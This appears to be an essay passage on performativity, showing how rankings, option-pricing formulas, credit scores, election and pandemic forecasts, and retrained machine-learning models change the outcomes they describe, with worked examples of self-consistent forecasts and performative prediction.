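To answer this objection, researchers need cases in which the published number changes but the school doesn't, or in which the same facts appear with and without the number. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) examines a case of the second kind. For some years, U.S. News printed numbered ranks for the leading universities and listed others alphabetically, while still publishing the data and method readers needed to work out the order themselves. Where the magazine printed the rank, a rise of one place increased applications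 by about 1%. Where it listed universities alphabetically, a rise in the rank implied by the data had no effect. If applicants had been responding to quality or to the underlying data, how the magazine ordered the list shouldn't have mattered.

Changes to a ranking's formula offer a similar test. In September 2026, Princeton lost first place among national universities to MIT after 15 years, when U.S. News introduced a factor for graduates' earnings by major (The Daily Princetonian, *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking*, 2026). *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings* (Wooten, 2026) reports that in the same month several of the best high schools around Buffalo fell thousands of places because New York State hadn't allowed the release of their Advanced Placement exam results. Teaching at those schools presumably hadn't become much worse, so if nearby house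 prices now fall relative to similar areas elsewhere, the ranking will be the most likely explanation. The test isn't perfect, because parents who read the local news know why the schools fell and may ignore the new rankings.

The sceptic is still right that the effect is too small to explain the difference between Princeton and an obscure college, since applications change by only 1% for each place in the ranking.

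### The Black–Scholes formula

Finance offers a clearer view of how a description can change its object, because the description is a formula and people can compare it with prices. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price on or before a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, and Robert Merton gave it roughly its present form. For an option that the holder can use only on the final date, on a share that pays no dividends, the price is

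*C* = *S N*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) − *K e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> *N*(*d*<sub>2</sub>),

where *d*<sub>1</sub> = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*) and *d*<sub>2</sub> = *d*<sub>1</sub> − *σ*√*T*.

*S* is the share price, *K* the strike price, *T* the time left in years, *r* the interest rate on a riskless loan, and *N* the cumulative normal distribution. A trader can look up everything in the formula except *σ*, the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates. If the share price and strike price are both $100, a year remains and interest is zero, a volatility of 20% gives an option price of $7.97 and a volatility of 30% gives $11.92. Traders can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate volatility from the option's price. If this option sells for $11.92, its "implied volatility" is 30%.

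The sociologist Donald MacKenzie used this formula to distinguish four ways a model can be performative. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises three of them. Performativity is generic if people use the model, effective if using it changes what they do, and Barnesian (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) if using it makes the world more like the model. The fourth is counterperformativity, in which using the model makes the world less like it.

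MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, give evidence that options traders used the Black-Scholes formula and that its use affected the market. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices calculated from the formula. The formula let traders compare dozens of different options on one share by a single number, and they began to talk of buying and selling volatility. A lawyer for the Chicago Board Options Exchange credited the formula with freeing options from their association with gambling.

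The Barnesian claim is harder to establish. When the Chicago exchange opened in April 1973, call options cost 30–40% more than the formula implied, and prices soon fell towards the formula's values. But the exchange had just replaced informal deals with standardised contracts and competing professional traders, which could have lowered prices by itself. MacKenzie and Bamford say it is impossible to separate the effect of this change from the effect of the formula.

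MacKenzie and Bamford have better evidence about implied volatility. In the model, volatility is a property of the share, so all options on a share should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price. Black told subscribers to look for pairs of options that broke this rule, buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Such trades raise the lower price and reduce the higher one, which brings the two implied volatilities together. Early econometric tests then found that the model fitted well on this point. Each step from instructions to trades to prices is plausible, but MacKenzie and Bamford present this explanation as a hypothesis.

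MacKenzie and Millo (2003) had put the point more strongly in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, arguing that the theory succeeded because markets changed to suit its assumptions and traders used it, not because it matched price patterns that already existed. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warned that sociologists would enjoy reading this as a debunking of economics, in which theories succeed only because people enact them. But people may also enact a theory because it is good, since a trader with a useless formula would have lost money and stopped using it.

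Another objection, made by Mäki in *Saving Austin From MacKenzie*, is that MacKenzie's use of the word "performativity" confuses causing something with constituting it. Austin's umpire puts a batsman out by saying so, whereas Black and Scholes didn't set any option's price by publishing a paper. MacKenzie and Bamford accept this and say they are studying causes and effects, not the philosophy of language.

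### When using a model makes it less accurate

In the 1980s investment firms sold "portfolio insurance", which used the Black–Scholes method to limit losses when share prices fell. Suppose an investor holds shares worth $100 each and wants to be sure of $90 a year from now. With volatility at 20% and interest at zero, she should keep about 73 of every 100 shares and hold the rest in cash. If the price soon drops to $90, she should keep only 54, so she sells 19. If it drops to $80, she should keep only 31, so she sells another 23. One investor can do this without affecting the market, but if many do it together, their sales push the price down, and they all have to sell more to follow the method.

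On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index had its worst one-day fall ever, 22.6%. The futures contract that portfolio insurers mostly traded fell 29%, which had a probability of about 10<sup>−160</sup> under the model's assumptions about share prices. Afterwards, implied volatilities stopped being equal across strike prices, and they have stayed unequal. Portfolio insurers used the model, so they helped undermine it to the extent that they made the crash worse. MacKenzie and Bamford add that nobody can say with confidence how much worse they made it.

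People can also undermine a measure by aiming at it. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 about monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, credit rating agencies let banks download the models they used to rate bundles of loans. The banks looked for the bundle with the highest interest that would still get a high rating. Because lenders charge more for riskier loans, this was usually the riskiest bundle that would pass. Subprime mortgage securities defaulted at around a hundred times the rate assumed in one agency's 2006 model. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the model's assumptions defensible given earlier experience, and blame the gaming that those assumptions made possible. The agencies maintained that their ratings were just opinions.

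The same effect occurs in a milder form at law schools. When a school uses scholarships to attract students with high test scores, its median score rises, so the published figure is accurate. But the figure becomes a worse guide to anything else about the school.

Ordinary software can also push outcomes either way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, observe that a video platform makes its own prediction come true if it prominently displays the videos it expects a visitor to like, whereas a service that predicts light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it. (Whether a forecaster can allow for such reactions and still be right is a separate mathematical question.)

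Scholars now apply the concept of performativity so widely that it risks losing its meaning. Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025), in *The modes of performativity*, analysed 6,741 works that use the term. One of them, Koray Caliskan, concedes in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026) that everything sometimes appeared performative, and proposes asking what a given description changes. De Unánue and Sobrino claim that deployed machine-learning systems are at least effectively performative, citing a prosecutor's office where a score affects which cases get attention and therefore which witnesses are interviewed. Their claim is convincing for the prosecutor's office, but Wisconsin's dropout warnings may well have changed nothing. On the loosest definition in *Performativity Untangled*, a scientist's assertion is performative if it has any downstream effects, which would include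 almost every statement that anyone hears. Data are needed to establish whether a particular score changes what it measures, and by how much.

### Surgeons who choose their patients

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. The states adjusted the rates for how ill each surgeon's patients were, but they relied on recorded facts, and a surgeon can see things about a patient that aren't in the records.

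Suppose the formula predicts a 3% risk of death for each of a surgeon's 100 patients, but she can tell that five of them face a 10% risk. She should expect 3.35 deaths against a predicted 3, which would make her look 12% worse than average. If she declines those five, both the expected and predicted deaths fall to 2.85, and her score becomes average although her surgery is no better.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues looked for this behaviour in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national data on elderly patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with changes in states that didn't. They also compared bypass patients, whom surgeons select, with all heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away. In the two states with report cards, bypass patients became healthier relative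 to heart attack patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

The comparison is between two states that published scores and states that did not, so it answers the objection that report cards merely revealed existing differences between surgeons. The shift in who got surgery is therefore well supported, unless something else changed in those two states at the same time. The motive for the shift has to be inferred, because insurance records list treatments but not the reasons for them. Another study, by Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998), found no sign that older New Yorkers had lost access to bypass surgery. Both results can be true, because the total number of operations can rise while the sickest patients get fewer of them.

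### School ratings and house valuations

GreatSchools, an American website, rates schools from 1 to 10, and property sites show its ratings beside homes for sale. In *Digitization and Divergence* (2019), Sharique Hasan and Anuj Kumar studied the ratings' effects by using differences in when they became available in each area between 2006 and 2015. After the ratings became available, areas with highly rated schools pulled further ahead of others in house values, incomes and education, and their racial and ethnic composition diverged too. Hasan and Kumar conclude that affluent, educated families were better able to act on the information.

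Their data show that areas changed after ratings arrived. The claim that families moved because they had read the ratings is an inference, as is the final step, in which richer children move in, get higher marks and raise the school's rating without any improvement in the teaching. The staggered timing helps answer the objection about existing differences only if the places that got ratings early weren't already diverging faster. David Figlio and Maurice Lucas gave a more direct answer in *What's in a Grade?* (2004). When Florida began giving schools letter grades, house prices responded to the letters even after allowing for the test scores behind them. The response faded as parents saw how much the grades varied from year to year.

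Zillow, an American property site, publishes an automated valuation called the Zestimate for most homes in the country. Sellers and buyers can both look it up. In *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (2022), Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu found that asking prices and sale outcomes responded to the Zestimate, and that the Zestimate in turn changed quickly once a home was listed or sold. A mistaken valuation could therefore pull the sale price towards it, and the error could persist because Zillow later uses sale prices to improve its model. In the paper's simulations, however, errors mostly faded, because buyers and sellers also have information about a house that the algorithm lacks.

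Their evidence is strongest on the link from a home's listing to its Zestimate, because that link runs through Zillow's own software. The link from the Zestimate to the sale price is less certain, since something like a new kitchen may raise both. The claim that errors fade depends on the simulation as well as the data.

### Credit scores outside lending

Lenders designed credit scores to predict whether borrowers will repay, but American insurers, landlords and employers also use people's credit records. In *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (2017), Akos Rona-Tas calls this "off-label" use, by analogy with drugs, and worries that it can trap people. For example, a man misses some payments, and an employer sees his record and hires somebody else. Without a wage he misses more payments, which makes the low score look like a good prediction.

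Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue more broadly in *Classification Situations* (2013) that as companies offer different prices and terms to people with different scores, the scores themselves begin to affect people's chances in life and come to resemble social class. Their historical and theoretical argument explains how scores could produce lasting differences between people, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference already existed.

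In *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (2020), Will Dobbie, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested how removing a bankruptcy from a person's credit record affects borrowing, employment and earnings. American credit agencies remove one kind of bankruptcy after seven years and another after ten. Because the timing is fixed, a person's score jumps when nothing else about her has changed. The researchers compared the two groups over time and found that removal substantially increased credit card and mortgage borrowing, but had a precisely estimated zero effect on employment and earnings.

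For lending, the record itself changes what happens to people, beyond the financial trouble it describes. For jobs, the result is evidence against Rona-Tas's example, at least among people whose bankruptcy is seven years old. Many of them may have found employers who don't check credit records, and a recent default might hurt an applicant more than an old one. Where an insurer uses credit records to set premiums, a worse record raises the premium by design. The higher premium might then cause people to fall behind on their loans, but that is still a guess.

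## Can a public forecast be accurate if people react to it?

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast could try to allow for the reaction before publishing. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this was hopeless. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his reasoning, an economic forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, which changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong. Forecasts of natural events, such as the motion of planets, don't have this problem because they don't affect the events.

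Morgenstern compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Moriarty expects Holmes to take the train all the way to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But if Moriarty expects him to get off earlier, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Any prediction of Holmes's choice that Holmes can read gives him a reason to do something else.

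According to *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), he also considered economic samples too small and too varied for statistical inference, though he contradicted himself in places. Better data might answer his objections to the samples, but people would still react to the forecast.

### The answer from 1954

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which can't influence events, from public ones, which can. It asks when a public prediction could change people's behaviour and still come true. Its example is the price of a commodity, which depends partly on the price suppliers expect. Also in 1954, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which might attract voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect).

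Let *f* be the published forecast of the share of people who will do something, and let *g*(*f*) be the share who do it after seeing that forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if it comes true after people react to it, so that *f* = *g*(*f*). At least one such forecast exists whenever *g* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

We can see why by raising the forecast gradually from 0% to 100%. At 0% the outcome can't be below the forecast, because a share can't be negative. At 100% the outcome can't be above the forecast. If the outcome never jumps as the forecast rises, it must equal the forecast somewhere along the way. In symbols, *g*(*f*) − *f* is at least zero when *f* = 0 and at most zero when *f* = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range.

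The proof doesn't establish how many accurate forecasts there are. If *g* is continuous and people always react against the forecast, there is exactly one, because the outcome falls as the forecast rises and the two can be equal at only one point. If people follow the forecast, there may be several.

One objection to Simon's proof is that people come in whole numbers, so the share who vote for someone can't vary continuously. This matters little in a large population if everybody switches at a slightly different forecast, because the best available forecast is then wrong by at most one person. The objection is serious if many people switch at the same forecast, or if a single official decides for everyone.

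### A new tunnel

Suppose a tunnel opens beside a busy bridge, and on the first morning every commuter in the city has to choose between them. A traffic app forecasts the share who will take the bridge. Commuters want to avoid the crowd, so the higher the forecast, the fewer take the bridge. If the app forecasts a share *f*, the share who actually take the bridge is *g*(*f*) = 0.9 − 0.6*f*. If the app forecasts that nobody will take the bridge, 90% take it, and if it forecasts that everybody will, 30% do.

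Setting *f* = 0.9 − 0.6*f* gives 1.6*f* = 0.9, so the only accurate forecast is 0.5625, or 56.25%.

Suppose that without any forecast 80% of commuters would take the bridge out of habit. The company that runs the app knows this and publishes 80%. Only 42% then take the bridge, so the forecast is off by 38 points. The prediction would have been correct if the company had kept it private. This is the failure Morgenstern had in mind, and the company can avoid it by publishing 56.25% instead.

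### A bank run

Depositors who fear that a bank will fail want to do what other depositors do. If most people keep their money in the bank, it is safe to do the same, but if most withdraw, the last in the queue may get nothing. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to illustrate self-fulfilling prophecies.

Suppose 10% of depositors withdraw their money if the published forecast is below 40%, and 80% withdraw otherwise. A forecast of 10% is accurate, and so is a forecast of 80%. The outcome jumps at 40%, so the 1954 theorem doesn't apply, but accurate forecasts exist anyway. (Continuity guarantees an accurate forecast but isn't necessary for one.)

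A forecaster who publishes one of these numbers is choosing whether the bank has a run. The evidence about depositors supports both numbers equally, so she can't use it to choose between them. A person or AI system rewarded only for accuracy would get a perfect score with either number.

A forecaster who is honestly uncertain can cause a run by trying not to take sides. Suppose she thinks that a run and a calm day are equally likely, so she publishes the average of 10% and 80%. That average, 45%, is above the threshold, so 80% of depositors withdraw.

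Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, finds that when everyone in a group copies what they expect others to do, nobody can reliably predict the group's behaviour in private, because it depends on expectations that may shift suddenly. But a public forecast comes true if everyone believes it. Publishing therefore makes such a group easier to predict, whereas Morgenstern feared it would make prediction harder.

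### When no published number is accurate

Now suppose people react against the forecast, as Holmes does, so that 80% act if it is below 50% and 20% act otherwise. A forecast of 80% is wrong because only 20% act, and a forecast of 20% is wrong because 80% act. The forecaster's smallest possible error is 30 points, when she publishes exactly 50% and 20% act.

The problem arises because people's response jumps at a single threshold. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the share who act would fall smoothly from 80% to 20% over that range, and a forecast of 50% would be accurate. Large crowds will often respond smoothly because people's thresholds differ, but a government or a bank with a fixed cut-off won't.

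*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with a single decision-maker. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. There are always few cases with distancing and always many without it. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no probability is correct.

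Jumps may not be the only obstacle to an accurate public forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Boeken and his co-authors avoid this problem with a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each action that might be taken. For example, the forecaster says that there will be few cases if the government imposes distancing and many if it doesn't. Both statements are true whatever the government does. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures under different levels of emissions. The method assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the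 action it is conditional on. If people read the forecast and stay at home of their own accord, the prediction for "no distancing" may still be wrong.

A conditional forecast, which predicts cases with and without distancing, can restore accuracy, but it still influences what people do. A government that wants few cases will compare the two predictions and impose distancing. The forecast has then determined the policy, even though the forecaster made no mistake and recommended nothing.

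### Accuracy is not neutrality

The tunnel example shows the same thing without any choice of forecast or any conditions. The app's forecast of 56.25% is exactly right, and any other number would have been wrong. Without a forecast, 80% of commuters would take the bridge, and publishing the forecast cuts that share to 56.25%. An inspector who compared the forecast with the traffic count would find no error, and might wrongly conclude that the app had only described the traffic.

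The accurate forecast would leave the total unchanged only if 56.25% of commuters would have taken the bridge without it. Even then, it could change which commuters took the bridge, much as the printout in Dane County seems to have changed who faced cash bail but not how many did.

The app's influence may fade on later mornings. In Palacio-Vera's model, people who avoid the crowd and partly correct their expectations after each mistake eventually reach the same total, whether or not they fully believed the forecast. For example, commuters who sat in traffic on the bridge on Monday try the tunnel on Tuesday. Depositors aren't drawn back to one particular outcome in this way, because whatever they expect of each other tends to come true. A forecast is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect when people follow each other than when they avoid each other.

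An accurate forecast can also lead to a bad outcome. The forecast that 80% of depositors will withdraw is accurate but ruins the bank, while a forecast of 30% would be wrong by 20 points and do no harm.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Simon's example has become easier to study because news organisations now publish each candidate's probability of winning as well as their share in the polls. A voter who thinks the result is certain has less reason to vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested this with a game in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). They gave 1,171 members of an online panel $15 each and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both set at random.

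Players voted less as the probability moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

A separate survey experiment with 4,151 people suggests why the two numbers differ. Participants read about an imaginary Senate race, with the same polling presented in different ways. Those told that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5% on average. Those told that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. Both forecasts accurately described the same polls, but the chance of winning made the race look much less close.

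The evidence about real turnout is weaker. About 93% of people in the survey said they would vote in the imaginary race, whichever version they saw. Saying so takes no effort, as Westwood and his colleagues point out, whereas people had to pay to vote in their game. But the game also left out party loyalty and most of the sense of duty that brings real voters to the polls. They cite a study of real elections in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. That effect is large, but an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does.

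Lower turnout doesn't necessarily make a forecast less accurate. Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 510 support the leader and 490 support her opponent, and 60% of each group would normally vote. She wins by 306 to 294. If a confident forecast of her victory lowers turnout by 3.4 points in both groups, she still wins, by about 289 to 277, and the forecast is correct. If it lowers turnout only among her supporters, she loses by 294 to 289, and the reaction to the forecast has made it wrong, even though fewer people stayed home than in the first case.

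Westwood and his colleagues suspect that the 2016 American presidential election was closer to the second case. The websites that published probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and Democrats were more likely than others to expect a decisive result. Forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning the election, but she lost Michigan by 0.2% and Wisconsin by 0.8%. The researchers acknowledge in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* that they can't say definitively whether forecasts decided the election. Clinton's loss alone is weak evidence that they did, because a candidate with an 85% chance should lose about one time in seven.

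According to a reply in the comments on *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, polls can influence votes in many ways in a primary, where there are many similar candidates and no party labels to guide voters, but much less in a contest between two parties. This seems plausible for the choice of candidate but less convincing for turnout, since a Democrat who would never vote Republican can still stay home.

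### Pandemic models

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published projections of the Covid-19 epidemic. As White recounts in *How models change the world*, the team predicted that the National Health Service would be overwhelmed within weeks without drastic action, and the British government abruptly changed its policy.

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, trace the Imperial report's influence through scientific advisers, ministers and the public. SAGE, the government's emergency advisory group, had been offering lists of possible measures. It first discussed the report on 16 March and two days later recommended a single measure, closing schools. One graph in the report showed demand for critical care beds far above the number available, and some advisers may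 not have seen before how large the gap was. The government adopted almost all of the Imperial team's recommended measures within days.

This is good evidence that a model changed policy, but poor evidence that description alone can do so. The report also called suppressing the epidemic "the only viable strategy at the current time", so ministers received a recommendation along with the graph.

Critics later called the model too pessimistic because fewer people died than in its worst scenarios. Van Basshuysen and his colleagues reply that those scenarios described what would happen if the government didn't take stronger measures. The lockdown changed which scenario came closest to reality without making the others false. Those scenarios can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the epidemic Britain would have had without the lockdown.

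The conditional forecasts also had a weakness, because the model's results were particularly sensitive to three inputs, including how far social distancing would reduce contacts. That depends on how people interpret the rules. Under a rule that allows a household to meet one other person, somebody could see a different friend every night or the same friend every time. A person frightened by the graph might choose the second, and publishing the projection would then have changed one of the model's inputs. People in many places reduced their contacts before governments told them to, but they may have been reacting to news of infections and not to any model. Van Basshuysen and his colleagues describe the model's direct effect on behaviour as more speculative than its effect on policy.

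They conclude that accuracy shouldn't be the only test of such a model. If a doctor warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking, and the patient quits and survives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. But they reject "wishful modelling", in which modellers adjust a model to get the reaction they want. People may judge a model's influence afterwards, but modellers shouldn't use that influence as a reason to build or choose one model over another.

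This rule is sensible when there is only one accurate forecast. It doesn't help the forecaster in the bank example, who has two accurate numbers and must choose between them on grounds other than accuracy or stay silent. Silence may not prevent a run either, because depositors will act on rumours instead.

### What the forecaster would need to know

Most forecasts reach few people, so forecasters can often ignore reactions to them as far as accuracy is concerned. Suppose only some commuters see and believe the traffic app, and 80% of the rest take the bridge, as they would without it.

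| Share of commuters who see and believe the forecast | Accurate forecast | Outcome if the app publishes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 65.4% | 61% |
| All | 56.25% | 42% |

With an audience of 5%, a company that ignores the reaction is wrong by less than two points. But the forecast isn't neutral for the people who read it. The share of them who take the bridge falls from 80% to 42%, but they are too few for the change to be noticeable in the city's total.

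A forecast seen by only a few people can also change what happens if those people have enough influence. SAGE and a few ministers were enough to change British policy. Other forecasts reach many people directly. Westwood and his colleagues counted more than 280,000 tweets linking to the main election forecasts between August 2016 and the election, and found that the forecasting websites had about half as much traffic as the *New York Times* on the day before the vote.

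The more serious objection is that forecasters rarely know *g* well enough to solve for *f*. Grunberg and Modigliani thought the main difficulty in predicting social events was making a correct private prediction. Palacio-Vera replies that their solution also requires the forecaster to know how far people will believe her, and that an accurate forecast may therefore exist that no one can find. As the table shows, if the company publishes 56.25% on the assumption that everyone believes the app, but only half of commuters do, 68% take the bridge and the forecast is wrong by about 12 points.

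A forecaster has to predict what people will think a forecast means, as well as whether they will believe it. In the survey experiment, people who saw an 87% chance of victory put the candidate's chance at about 70% on average, and 38% of all participants gave the same number for the candidate's vote share and chance of winning. People's responses to forecasts can also change over time. Van Basshuysen and his colleagues suggest that scepticism about the Imperial projections may have made the British government less willing to impose a second lockdown when SAGE called for one in autumn 2020.

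Not knowing *g* is most dangerous near a threshold. Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and equilibria*, argues that simple economic models can describe these feedback loops, but that theorists and the people involved sometimes lack the information to locate the tipping points. In the bank example, a forecaster who believes the threshold is 50% would see no danger in publishing 45%.

A forecaster who can't estimate how people will react may be able to avoid most of the reaction's effect by forecasting only a short way ahead. Boeken and his co-authors mention a Covid-19 forecasting project that chose periods too short for new public health measures to change the numbers much. Such a forecast can be accurate and barely affect the quantity it predicts, but still change decisions. Hospital managers who see a forecast of next week's Covid admissions may cancel routine operations to free up beds, even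 though the same number of Covid patients will arrive.

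## What happens when a model is trained on outcomes it helped to cause?

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can publish a forecast, see what happens and try again. Companies that use machine learning do something like this whenever they retrain a model. A lender trains a model on past loans, uses it to set the terms of new ones, and later trains the next version on how those loans turned out. If some borrowers defaulted because a bad score had raised their interest rate, the new model learns that people like them are bad risks.

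In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt published a mathematical framework for this process, which they called performative prediction. In it, *θ* stands for a model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to missed payments, and *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those parameters. The framework allows this distribution to depend on the model, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes it is the same whichever model is in use.

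A loss function, ℓ(*θ*; *z*), measures the model's error on a data point *z*, for instance as the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub>[ℓ(*θ*; *z*)].

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A developer can test for stability by comparing the model with alternatives on the data the model produced. Testing for optimality would require judging each alternative on the data it would have produced, so the developer would need to know how people would have reacted to it.

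### The biased coin as a loan

The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, an example we adapt here to loans. Half of a bank's applicants have a steady job (*X* = +1) and half don't (*X* = −1). The bank's model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + *θX*. Applicants with higher predictions get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay, so the true probability is 1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*. Here *μ* is the effect of the job itself and *ε* is the strength of the prediction's effect. Let *μ* be 0.2 and *ε* be 0.25.

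Suppose the first model predicts 50% for everyone. All applicants pay the same interest, and 70% of those with steady jobs repay. The bank retrains the model on this result, and the new model predicts 70% for that group. Their loans become cheaper, and 75% repay. The next model predicts 75%, and 76.25% repay. The predictions approach 76.7%, where *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.267. That forecast is self-consistent, and the model that makes it is stable.

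This model doesn't have the lowest error. With squared loss, the performative risk in this example is 1/4 − 2*μθ* + (1 − 2*ε*)*θ*², which is lowest at *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) = 0.4.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job: predicted chance of repaying | 76.7% | 90% |
| Steady job: actual chance | 76.7% | 80% |
| No steady job: predicted chance | 23.3% | 10% |
| No steady job: actual chance | 23.3% | 20% |
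| Average squared error | 0.179 | 0.170 |

The optimal model's predictions are off by 10 percentage points for both groups, but its error is lower. Squared error is the sum of the outcome's unpredictability, *p*(1 − *p*), and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability *p*. The stable model has no gap, so all of its 0.179 error comes from unpredictability. The optimal model's gap adds 0.010, but its exaggerated predictions make borrowers' behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error from unpredictability to 0.160.

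Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well, learning and steering. Learning means fitting current data better, and steering means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If the bank replaced the stable model with the optimal one and borrowers didn't react, its error would rise from 0.179 to 0.197. The borrowers' reaction then lowers the error by 0.027.

Part of this gain in accuracy comes at the expense of people without steady jobs, who now repay 20% of the time instead of 23.3%. Nobody at the bank has to wish them harm for this to happen, as long as the bank chooses the model with the lowest error after deployment. (Whether an AI system trained for accuracy would learn to steer is a separate question.)

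The stable model isn't neutral either. Its figures are accurate, but using it widens the gap in repayment between people with and without steady jobs. When everyone paid the same interest, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second repaid. Under the stable model, 76.7% and 23.3% do.

### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of the 2020 paper is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where each symbol stands for a condition.

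If the sensitivity is *ε*, changing the model's parameters moves the distribution of data by at most *ε* times the size of the change. The movement is measured by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth.

The strong convexity of the loss, *γ*, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best ones. If the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, like a shallow bowl, a small change in the data can move that point a long way. Sharper curvature limits this movement.

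If the loss has smoothness *β*, moving a data point changes the slope of the loss by at most *β* times the distance moved.

Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. In the loan example, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so retraining converges if *ε* is below 1. With *ε* at 0.25, the gap for applicants with steady jobs falls by three-quarters each round, from 26.7 points to 6.7, 1.7 and 0.4.

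Now suppose the bank lends much larger sums to people with good predictions, so that each extra point of predicted repayment lowers actual repayment by 1.5 points. Starting from 50%, retraining moves the predictions for people with steady jobs to 70%, 40%, 85% and 17.5%, after which they alternate between 100% and 0%. A forecast of 58% would have come true, but the bank never reaches it by retraining alone. The existence proof of 1954 therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will lead to an accurate forecast.

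Many real decisions break the sensitivity condition because they depend on a cut-off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. A tiny change in the prediction can move a pupil across the cut-off and abruptly change her prospects.

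### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo's paper offers a way to deal with cut-offs. The method is designed to produce calibrated forecasts, so that an event forecast at 30% happens in 30% of such cases. An algorithm revises its forecasting rule after each outcome so that past errors cancel out, and the final predictor picks one of these past rules at random for each new case. Perdomo proves that the resulting forecasts are approximately calibrated however abruptly people react, provided that forecasts change only outcomes and not the model's inputs. In many cases, the method needs no more data than ordinary machine learning.

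The randomness is essential because sometimes no single forecast is right, as with the crowd in which 80% act if the forecast is below 50% and 20% act otherwise. If the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 50% and 49.9%, the average forecast and the average outcome are both about 50%, even though each day's forecast is wrong by about 30 points. The method passes Perdomo's tests because they treat nearly equal forecasts alike, but an inspector who looked separately at the days with a forecast of 49.9% would see that 80% acted.

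Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose an event's probability is always one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that mixes 50% with a number just above it is calibrated on average, but its squared error is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 0% would give the event a 1% chance and a forecast of 100% would give it a 99% chance, so either would have an error of only 0.01.

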